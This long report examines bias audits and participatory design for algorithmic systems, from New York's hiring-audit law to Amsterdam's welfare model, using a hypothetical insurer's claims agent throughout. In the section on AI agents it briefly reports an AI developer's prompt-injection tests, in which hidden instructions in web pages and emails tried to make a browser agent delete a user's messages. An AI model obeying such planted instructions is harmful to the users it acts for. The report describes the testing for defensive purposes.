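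An employer without a published audit may still be complying with the law. It might not use an automated tool for jobs in the city, or it might use one that the law doesn't cover. DLA Piper explains that the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 40% on an interview and 20% on experience could argue that the tool falls outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, and they don't have to publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

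The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) states that 96% of the audits Wright's team found reported impact ratios above the rough 0.80 threshold. The figure may refer to individual ratios, since no whole number out of 18 reports gives 96%. An employer with a poor result has a reason to drop the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits could look good even if many hiring tools are biased.

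Unlike outsiders, a regulator can ask an employer how it uses a tool. The New York State Comptroller examined how well the city's consumer and worker protection agency did this between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

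The 17 problems were "potential" violations, and some may have involved the same company. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the agency was checking little beyond whether a document existed. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement across the agency under its new commissioner, which could also change how employers treat the audit law.

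*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* points out that Local Law 144 also creates no duty to repair a disparity. In Illinois, using AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But Illinois, unlike New York, does not require a yearly audit to reveal such effects.

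These findings are about compliance and enforcement, so they don't show that bias audits fail when employers carry them out properly. Nobody appears to have compared hiring before and after a Local Law 144 audit, so the law's effect on applicants remains unknown.

### When a finding leads to a remedy

The Netherlands went further for students whom a government algorithm had treated unequally, though the remedy came late. The Dutch education agency, DUO, paid higher grants to students who lived away from their parents and checked whether they really did. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to help choose whom to investigate. The algorithm gave more than 350,000 students a risk score based on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the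 use of these apparently neutral criteria disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background.

After people raised concerns about bias, DUO obtained figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, and the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed them. Holstege and colleagues later audited the algorithm again to test a method that sorts students into groups without data on origin. In the 2014 data, the algorithm classed 50% of one group as high-risk, and an estimated 41% of that group had a non-European background. In the group with the fewest high-risk students, the figures were 3% and 10%.

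In 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced a compensation plan of €61 million. This is one of the few published cases in which an audit contributed to people receiving money. But the audit came after concerns had been raised, so it mainly confirmed and measured the unequal treatment. It also came more than ten years after DUO began using the algorithm, which was simple enough to check with a spreadsheet in the first year.

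The auditors could measure which students the algorithm flagged, but not how often it flagged them wrongly. They knew the result of DUO's manual review for only 3,179 students, and those students came from the checks whose fairness was in question. The insurer has the same problem if it examines only claims that members appeal.

Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, and found several disparities but did not describe any fixes. Staff at the service searched a commercial platform, TalentClue, for suitable candidates and sent employers a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022.

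Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the ratio was 0.79. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, were missing from the data.

The audit couldn't establish why. The vendor didn't disclose how its platform matched and ranked candidates, and the data lacked candidates' skills and experience. Staff also kept no record of their search terms or their reasons for rejecting people. Galdón-Clavell recommends keeping these records and monitoring the disparities continuously. Similarly, if the supplier of the insurer's agent refused to explain an update, the insurer might see more wrong denials without being able to find the cause.

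A June 2022 settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta included numeric targets and repeated checks, which most audits lack. The case concerned software that decides which Facebook users see a housing advertisement. Even if an advertiser targeted men and women equally, the software could show the advertisement mostly to men. Meta agreed to build a system that makes the audience that sees an advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it.

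By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference between the two audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when comparing the sexes, and for 81% when comparing estimated racial and ethnic groups. An independent reviewer checked Meta's figures every four months, and the court's oversight was to last until June 2026.

Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the new system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The system reduced the difference between the audiences, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement's targets were also based on how often an advertisement appeared, not how many people saw it. Meta could therefore have come closer to a target by showing the same woman an advertisement for a flat five times instead of showing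 it to five women.

The targets led to a measurable repair, but there is much weaker evidence that more people found homes, because nobody measured that. A regulator that set the insurer a target for equal denial rates would run a similar risk. The insurer could meet the target by denying more valid claims from patients of large hospitals, which would not help patients of small clinics.

### How long an audit stays valid

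An audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied this in Cook County, Illinois. The county bases property tax on each home's estimated value, which it keeps fixed for three years. It had long assessed cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid a higher effective tax rate.

Liu measures the unfairness with a slope, $\beta$:

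$$\frac{\text{assessed value}}{\text{sale price}} \propto (\text{sale price})^{\beta}$$

If the slope $\beta$ is zero, the county assesses all homes at the same share of their price. In Chicago the slope was about −0.43 in 2020, so doubling a home's price lowered the share by about 26%. In 2021 the county introduced a machine-learning model with better data on location. The slope moved about halfway to zero, so doubling the price lowered the share by about 14%. The estimate is somewhat uncertain because the county has only three assessment areas to compare, but the improvement appeared immediately and lasted for the two years that Liu examined.

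The same model brought no detectable gain in the southern suburbs in 2023, partly because unfairness there had already fallen by itself. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. As cheap homes gained value, their fixed assessments became a smaller share of their price. The slope went from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county changed any of its 2017 assessments, so an auditor who measured it at both times would have reported an improvement of about a sixth that the county had done nothing to produce.

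Prices then stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, just as the new model's values took effect. Its values there were too high because it had been trained on prices from the boom. The same office ran the same model in both cases, but an audit would have found a large gain in Chicago in 2021 and none in the south two years later.

In the Barcelona figures, the gap between the shares of men and women who were shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. If an auditor had published a critical report in 2018, the drop would have looked like proof that the report worked. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same, so part of the apparent progress came from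 shortlisting a smaller share of people.

The claims agent's results could drift in the same way. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly denied 1.5% of valid claims from patients of large hospitals and 4% from patients of small clinics, who filed a fifth of all valid claims. If the insurer expands into rural areas and small-clinic patients come to file half of the valid claims, the overall rate of wrong denials rises from 2% to 2.75%, even though the agent treats every claim as it did before.

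Liu observes that audit laws schedule audits by the calendar, as New York's does, or after changes to the system, as the EU's does. Liu would instead schedule them after changes in the market that the algorithm prices. The insurer could retest the agent whenever the share of claims from small clinics changes by more than five percentage points. It would still need to retest after changes to the agent, which happen far more often than changes to a county's valuation model.

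### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Researchers have tested auditor independence most rigorously on factories. In Gujarat, India, the law required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state regulator at 473 plants.

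Plants in the control group kept the existing arrangement. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to accuracy.

Under the existing arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

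The trial assigned plants to the new arrangement at random, so it shows cause in a way the AI cases can't, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered most. Auditors who expect a second measurement may be honest even when the plant pays them, and auditors may be careless even if the plant can't dismiss them.

More frequent checks don't seem to be enough on their own. The same research group later reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that doubling inspections of randomly chosen plants in Gujarat improved compliance only slightly. This was probably partly because the regulator's staff, who already knew which plants were likely to be the worst, didn't choose where the extra inspections went.

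The trial is only indirect evidence about AI, partly because AI audits are harder to check. A second team can measure smoke from the same chimney and get a comparable number, but two examiners may disagree about whether a claim was valid, and an agent may behave differently when an auditor runs it again. Gujarat's plants also faced a legal limit and a regulator that could close them, so an honest report could lead to punishment, whereas an employer in New York with an impact ratio of 0.5 has not broken any numerical limit.

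The incentives are much more similar. An audit firm that wants an insurer to renew its contract has the same reason to be lenient as one that wants a dye factory to renew. A regulator could copy most of Gujarat's design by assigning auditors to insurers, paying them from an industry levy, and having independent examiners re-decide a random sample of the audited claims. If it started with a randomly chosen half of the insurers, it could also test whether the design reduces wrong denials.

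### What is known about AI agents

No published study appears to have measured how a deployed AI agent performed before and after an independent audit. All the evidence so far comes from systems that score, classify, price or select, or from outside AI.

The nearest example is Anthropic's test of its own agent, which operates a web browser. Before giving a pilot version to 1,000 users, the company attacked it with instructions hidden in web pages and emails, such as an order to delete the user's messages. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports that 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new protections and 11.2% with them. This shows that testers can find a fault in an agent and developers can partly repair it. But Anthropic chose the attacks, made the repairs and reported the results itself, and the figures don't show whether users suffered less harm.

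Agents are easier to audit in some ways. For example, the insurer could run the old and new versions of its claims agent on the same 500 closed claims, much as the health researchers ran two versions of the risk score on the same patients. Any difference beyond the agent's normal variation between runs would be due to the change. Finding out whether members benefit would be harder, because a clinic may respond differently to the new agent's emails, and closed claims can't show how it would respond. The insurer would have to use the repaired version on a random half of new claims and the old version on the rest, then have examiners re-decide a sample from both halves. It should run this trial only if it doesn't already know that the old version is worse, or if it can't roll out the repair to everyone at once.

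### Conditions that recur

The cases differ too much to show which features make an audit effective, but five features recur: access, independence, publication, a duty to repair, and retesting.

| Case | What the auditors could examine | Who audited | Duty to repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Public access to the products | Outside researchers | None | Yes, by one of the same researchers and a colleague |
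| Health-risk algorithm | Scores and medical records | Outside researchers | None | On past records |
| Local Law 144 | Mostly the employer's own data | A firm that the employer hires | None in that law | Yearly, if the employer keeps using the tool |
| Dutch student grants | Agency data and national statistics | A non-profit working with the agency | Discrimination law | None; DUO no longer used the algorithm |
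| Barcelona Activa | Five years of records, but not the platform's logic | An audit firm with EU research funding | Discrimination law | None reported |
| Meta's advertisements | Meta's delivery figures | An independent reviewer | Numeric targets in the settlement | Every four months |
| Gujarat's factories | The plants' emissions | Randomly assigned auditors | Legal pollution limits | Random repeat measurements |

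How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products that any developer could buy, because they needed only photographs whose correct labels they already knew. Obermeyer's team had to see patients' medical records, because the scores alone would have looked reasonable. Like Obermeyer's team, an auditor of the claims agent needs more than the system's output, because they have to know which claims were valid.

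Publication seems to have worked in the face-analysis case partly because the researchers named several competitors at once, and none of them wanted to be the last with a known fault. Publication works less well when the audited organisation decides whether to publish, as New York's few and mostly favourable audits suggest. Members of a health plan would learn more if every insurer had to publish the same measure on the same date.

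A duty to repair needs a measure of what people gain. Meta's duty was precise, but it concerned the make-up of an audience. For the insurer, a better duty would be to reduce wrong denials for the group that suffers most of them without increasing them for anyone else. A regulator would also have to allow for chance. At a true wrong-denial rate of 4%, the 1,800 valid claims from small clinics would produce about 72 wrong denials in an average month, but a count between 56 and 88 would be within normal variation.

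Someone other than the organisation that made the repair should do the retest. After the face-analysis audit, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the results in which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out the hard cases. The insurer could similarly make its agent look more accurate than it is by leaving out every claim the agent had escalated to an examiner. A retest also has to look for new faults, because a repair can move a bias from one group to another, as Amsterdam found when it tried out a corrected version of its welfare model.

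## What does participatory design require?

An auditor checks the claims agent against stated criteria. In participatory design, workers and affected people help set those criteria. The insurer therefore has to settle whom to involve, which choices to open to them, and whether they advise or decide.

### From Scandinavian workplaces to Arnstein's ladder

Participatory design comes from projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions ran together in the 1970s, when employers had begun to automate skilled work as well as routine tasks. According to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025), designers had to learn how people did their jobs while workers learned what the technology could do. The unions wanted a say in how employers used computers, not just software that was easy to use.

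*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks participation by how much power people gain from it, using examples from US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. On the two lowest of its eight rungs, officials only try to win people over or "cure" them. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can hear and be heard, but officials keep the right to decide. People share or hold that right only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

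Four degrees of participation are enough for the claims agent. The table applies them to the insurer's rule that the agent proposes denying a claim if a clinic hasn't sent records within ten days.

| Degree | What the insurer does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains the rule to members | The insurer |
| Consulting | Asks members what they think of the rule | The insurer, which can ignore the answers |
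| Designing together | Drafts and tests other rules with members, examiners and clinics | The insurer, from options it didn't write alone |
| Sharing the decision | Needs a panel's agreement before a rule takes effect | The insurer and the panel |

Consulting people can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who used expensive local shops needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shops gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit services instead. Arnstein objected that consultation alone does not guarantee such a result.

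Answers also depend on which options people know about. Surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A member asked how many reminders she wants may not know that the insurer could phone the clinic instead.

Most AI projects stay near the consulting level. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 self-described participatory projects. All 80 let people influence the user interface, but only eight gave them any say over how the model worked, and none let them reject AI altogether. Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, 57 met participants only once. One researcher said in an interview that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

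Arnstein worried that a token process lets officials claim they considered everyone. Sharing decisions has difficulties too, because the panel is unelected, generous claims rules may raise premiums for members who never attended a meeting, and the insurer stays legally responsible for what the agent does. These are good reasons to limit a panel to specified decisions, but not to deny it decision-making power altogether.

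### A process for the claims agent

The insurer needs to involve several kinds of people because each sees a different part of a claim. Patients know what it is like to be asked for the same letter a third time while they are ill. Examiners know which proposed denials tend to be wrong. Doctors can judge how a delay affects a patient, and a clinic's receptionist may know why the insurer's emails go unanswered. People who gave up after a denial instead of appealing are the easiest to miss, but the insurer can use its records to invite a random sample of them.

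Recruiting whoever is easy to reach leaves out some of the people a system affects. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) helped people in Pittsburgh design an algorithm for sharing out donated food. They recruited mostly through a non-profit's mailing list, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who ate the food took no part, partly because the non-profit didn't have their contact details. Staff at food pantries and similar organisations spoke for them instead. A health insurer has its members' contact details, so it can invite them directly.

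Before the first meeting, the insurer should write down what the panel may decide. It might let the panel set the number of records requests and the wording of denial letters, but ask only for advice on the $800 threshold for reviewing payments. The panel could not change legal duties, such as having a qualified professional judge medical necessity. The list should also cover whether the agent may propose denials at all. If that is already settled, the insurer should say so, or participants will spend time on a decision they can't affect.

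Participants also need to be paid. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour. Mushkani (2026) reviewed four urban AI projects in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* and found that only one had published its payment terms. If the insurer paid 16 people $60 an hour, which is what an examiner costs it, 12 hours of meetings would cost $11,520. Having people review all of the agent's actions for a single day would cost more. Some patients may need payment in another form, because cash can reduce their benefits.

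Training works best when people try the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes four workshops on supervising an AI that grades university exams. Participants first had 20 minutes to check its marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. They then discussed what had been difficult, sorted their needs into groups and built a paper mock-up of a better screen. Patients will probably have more useful views on the examiner's screen if they have spent 20 minutes approving denials than if they have only seen a slide about it.

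A paper mock-up can't show how an agent will interpret a rule. If the panel agrees that the agent must make "reasonable efforts" to find missing records, the insurer should test the agent with that instruction on closed claims in an isolated copy of its system, with simulated replies from clinics. The panel can then watch what the agent does when an email bounces. If it resends the message and proposes a denial, the panel can replace "reasonable efforts" with "phone the clinic before proposing a denial".

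The next step is a record of what participants asked for and what happened to each demand. Mushkani proposes a "participation ledger" that links a contribution to the resulting change and to a test that anyone can repeat later. For the knee scan, the entry might read:

- **Demand:** a clinic's silence must not count against a patient if the insurer's message never arrived.
- **Change:** the agent checks delivery records before it proposes a denial.
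- **Test:** a claim with a bounced email, which must not end in a proposed denial.

The insurer would rerun the test whenever it changed the model or its tools. Under the ledger, a patients' representative could have the power to pause a function until it passes the test. The insurer should also list the demands it rejected and why, or the record will make the process look more successful than it was.

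Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format but hasn't tested the ledger in a working service. The ledger records what an organisation says it changed, so an auditor still has to confirm the change. Mushkani also warns that firms might concentrate on filling in the fields, and that a traceable record could expose their critics. For example, a member with an open claim has reason to want her name left out.

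Finally, the panel has to meet again once the agent is handling real claims. After three months, the panel could compare wrong denials at small and large clinics and hear from members who gave up. It should also meet again when the agent gets a new tool or a replacement model, since the panel agreed to rules for a different system.

### The choices that agents open up

Developers usually choose how independently an agent works before anyone considers the people around it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) finds that existing frameworks for agent autonomy follow this order, with the human's role determined by the developer's choice. Participants can reverse the order by first specifying what a person must do and then limiting the agent to the remaining tasks.

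Participants can start by deciding what the agent must not do. Members may accept an agent that reads their policy but not one that searches their full medical history for a reason to refuse a claim. Examiners might forbid the agent to close a case that a colleague has open. The insurer can enforce these bans by not giving the agent the tools for those actions, as it does with changes to bank details.

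Deciding when a person must step in is harder, because people readily ask for human involvement everywhere. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures* (2025), professional designers discussed fictional agents and wanted autonomy to depend on the stage of the work and how critical the task was. One said an agent should always leave "the last decision to the human". Preferences about imaginary agents can be a poor guide to practice. Requiring an agent to ask first also helps only if people refuse the requests they should, which Yan's participants often failed to do.

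A panel needs to know how much staff time its requests would take. Having a person spend one minute checking a records request on each of 1,000 daily claims, for example, would take almost 17 hours a day. The insurer could offer the panel a fixed ten hours of examiners' time and ask where it would help most. Patients might spend it on phone calls to clinics, while examiners might want longer to read proposed denials.

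*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) finds that people judge separately how much work an AI should do, how closely they want to stay involved, how far it should lead, and who should make the important decisions. A single setting from "manual" to "automatic" can't express these preferences, because a patient may be happy for an agent to follow up on her paperwork but want to approve any message that mentions her diagnosis.

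The insurer has to choose when to tell members about the agent, as well as how to word the notice. It could tell them when they join, when they file a claim, or when the agent is about to do something that affects them. The last is the most useful for the knee scan, because a message saying "your clinic hasn't answered us at this address" gives the member a chance to correct the mistake.

Participants can also decide how people can reach a human. They might require a phone number on every message and a reply within one working day from someone who can change the result. Examiners should help set that deadline, since they will have to meet it.

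While a member contests a decision, a panel could require the insurer to keep the claim open, show it as "under review" in her online account and have a different examiner decide it. If the agent pays a claim by mistake, the panel could limit how long the insurer has to ask for the money back. Zhu and Cai treat affected people's complaints as evidence for checking and repairing a system, so the insurer should also look for other claims with the same fault.

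### Workshops, juries and worker consultation

A workshop gathers a small invited group for a few hours to produce ideas, stories or mock-ups. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about AI agents, with 8, 6 and 43 people. In the first two, members of the public (including retirees, priests and journalists) completed stories about waking up to find that something extraordinary or awful had happened with an agent. Stories like these can uncover fears that a questionnaire would miss, but the organisers choose which fears to act on.

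*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) brought managers and workers together to imagine agents that stand in for a manager. Managers pictured delegating their authority to the agent, workers pictured taking orders from it, and each wrote a short story about the result. Mixed groups reveal disagreements early, but examiners at the insurer might speak less freely in front of the manager who sets their quotas, so they should also meet alone.

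These recent studies mostly involved the general public, office workers and designers. Research in which patients or benefit recipients set the rules for a working agent is much harder to find, although these two groups have more at stake.

A citizens' jury is more formal. The organisers choose perhaps 12 to 24 people by lottery, often adjusted for age, sex and income. The jurors hear and question experts over several days, discuss the trade-offs and make recommendations, giving their reasons. Delgado and colleagues contrast this kind of deliberation with polls, which don't allow for people changing their minds as they learn.

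A jury would suit a broad question, such as whether the insurer should accept more wrong payments to avoid wrong denials. A lottery may leave out the people who know most about the problem, though. If the insurer has wrongly denied a claim from 2% of members, the chance that a random jury of 20 includes none of them is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

The insurer could reserve seats for them or call them as witnesses.

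Worker consultation differs from both because examiners elect or appoint representatives, who can return to the subject for years. These representatives can also bargain, for example by accepting the agent in exchange for lower daily quotas, but they have no mandate from patients.

### How WeBuildAI turns people's choices into rules

WeBuildAI produces a working decision rule instead of recommendations. The non-profit in the Pittsburgh project, 412 Food Rescue, had to choose which organisation should receive each donation. Sending food to a nearby organisation saves volunteers a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so people in greater need may get less. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants: the non-profit's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. The method had five steps:

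1. The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.
2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients and chose who should get the food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor.
3. Participants who wanted to could write their own rule, giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 pairs to update the first model.
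4. Fifteen people compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten chose the one learned from their answers and five chose the rule they had written.
5. For each donation, every person's chosen model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings.

The learned model is a weighted sum. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are a recipient's values on the factors and $\beta_{i1}, \dots, \beta_{in}$ are person $i$'s weights, the score is

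$$\beta_{i1}x_1 + \beta_{i2}x_2 + \dots + \beta_{in}x_n$$

Using two methods helped people notice their own inconsistencies. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she wrote her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter.

The voting rule is the Borda count. With three options, a person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. Suppose the insurer used it to decide which of three delayed claims an examiner should open first, with 100 votes divided among three groups:

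| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | Physiotherapy | Knee scan | Heart surgery |
| Doctors | 30 | Heart surgery | Knee scan | Physiotherapy |
| Examiners | 20 | Knee scan | Heart surgery | Physiotherapy |

The knee scan gets 50 + 30 + 40 = 120 points, physiotherapy gets 100 and heart surgery gets 80. The knee scan wins although only the smallest group put it first, because options that many people find acceptable score well under the Borda count. If each group had equal votes, heart surgery would move up to second, so whoever divides the votes has a lot of power.

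In Pittsburgh, the participants helped decide how to divide the votes. On average, they gave 46% to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave the staff the most because they thought the staff knew the whole operation. An insurer could make the same argument, but its financial interests conflict with its members' far more than a food charity's conflict with a food pantry's.

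The example also shows why some rules should not be put to a vote. Urgent heart surgery should never go to the back of the queue, however people vote. In Pittsburgh, the algorithm showed a dispatcher its top 12 options with reasons, and the dispatcher chose. The method suits repeated choices among known options. It is less well suited to an agent's other work, such as writing emails, because nobody can list every possible email in advance.

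### What the law requires

The law mostly requires organisations to tell people about AI, and less often to consult them. Under the AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (SpringLex, 2024). According to TechRound, organisations must also tell people when AI supports decisions that affect them, and those people can ask for an explanation if a decision has legal effects. These duties concern high-risk systems, so they may not cover the private insurer's claims agent, though AI software that evaluates the examiners' performance would be high-risk.

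The Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before use. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that the duty covers public authorities and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices. The duty also covers private firms that provide public services. The deployer must send the results to a regulator, according to the text of the Act on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* page.

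Involving affected people in that assessment is optional. The European Commission's page on *Recital 96* states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate, so an insurer could assess its pricing agent without speaking to any patients and still comply.

The GDPR goes slightly further. An organisation that plans high-risk processing, such as large-scale use of health data, must assess how the processing would affect people and, where appropriate, seek the views of those people or their representatives. This requirement probably covers the claims agent, so the insurer would have to seek these views or justify not doing so, though it wouldn't have to follow them.

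Workers have stronger rights in some countries, and the AI Act leaves these in place (European Commission, *Recital 92*). In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and the employer must tell it in good time about plans to use AI in work processes. If the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats outside expertise as necessary, and the employer normally pays for it.

A German works council has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer can't introduce it without the council's agreement. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. An insurer in Germany would very likely need that agreement before using software to record how long each examiner spends on a file or how many planted errors she catches.

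This gives examiners influence over how the insurer tests human oversight, while patients, who are harmed by missed errors, have no equivalent right. The works council might reasonably ask for results by team, so that managers can't punish individuals. Patients might want the insurer to identify and retrain an examiner who misses nearly every wrong denial. A panel that includes both groups could propose a compromise, such as individual results that only a trainer sees, but in Germany the works council would still have to agree to it.

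## Does participation make deployed systems more trustworthy?

Most studies of participation measure how fair people think the process was, or what it changed in the design, but not the decisions the system makes once deployed. For example, a panel of members and examiners might help write the rules for an insurer's claims agent and consider the process fair. Their rules might also differ from the ones the insurer would have written alone. But finding out whether the insurer then denies fewer valid claims requires measuring its decisions after launch.

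Arguments for participation often start from a failure it might have prevented. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* (2023) describes a man who struggled with a state agency's online benefits system, and argues that testing with users could have avoided such harm. That is plausible for a confusing form, since a few applicants could quickly find the problem, but less obvious for a bias that appears only across thousands of decisions.

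Participation can also make people much happier with a process while barely changing its result. Benjamin Olken's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010) reports an experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were choosing local projects, such as roads or wells. Randomly chosen villages voted directly, while in the others, representatives chose at meetings. Villagers who voted were far more satisfied and expected more benefit from the projects, but voting had a much smaller effect on which projects were chosen. An insurer's panel could likewise win members' approval without changing the agent's rules much.

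### WeBuildAI on past donations

Lee and colleagues report that participants in the WeBuildAI project in Pittsburgh trusted the food-sharing algorithm they had helped to build and considered it fair. They also became more sympathetic to the non-profit that has to decide how to share the food. Eight of the 23 participants left before the end because their schedules or jobs changed. The 15 who stayed had put months of work into the algorithm, so an organisation that took no part might judge it differently.

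Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. Before the project, 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient.

The researchers ran the algorithm on past data and compared its choices with those of the human dispatchers. It sent more food to organisations in greater need without hurting efficiency, which they defined by how far the food travelled.

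That result comes from a replay of old donations. In live use, a dispatcher would choose from the algorithm's 12 suggestions and could keep picking the most convenient one. Suppose dispatchers now send 40 of every 100 donations to high-need areas, and always following the algorithm's first choice would raise that to 60. If they follow the first choice half the time and otherwise choose as before, they would send 50, which is only half the improvement.

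The comparison also can't show how much participation contributed. The researchers might have done just as well by writing an algorithm themselves with the same data on poverty and distance. Testing that would require comparing the participants' algorithm with one designed without them, as well as with the human dispatchers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than Pittsburgh and tried its model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants, against the advice of their representatives. Smart Check was meant to pick out applications that needed investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives an account of the project from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

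When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant, and sometimes visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over this first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

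City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. Two more meetings failed to persuade them. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections:

- Treating age and similar characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
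- The city would process a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, but the city continued with the project. Paul de Koning, the pilot's manager, thought the council would never have approved Smart Check because its members feared another scandal and there was "too much emotion" in the group. He may be right about the mood of the meetings, but that doesn't answer the second objection. A calm person could also agree with the council, because whether 3% is enough to justify screening everyone is a value judgement.

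### The bias tests

The finished model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each application a risk score. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and left out gender, nationality and age.

Leaving out nationality didn't prevent bias. In May 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

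How biased a model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
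| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. By the fourth, it was harsher on Dutch applicants, because a larger share of those it flagged were flagged wrongly. As in the dispute over COMPAS scores, narrowing one of these gaps can widen another. City officials chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is defensible, and applicants could have helped to make it.

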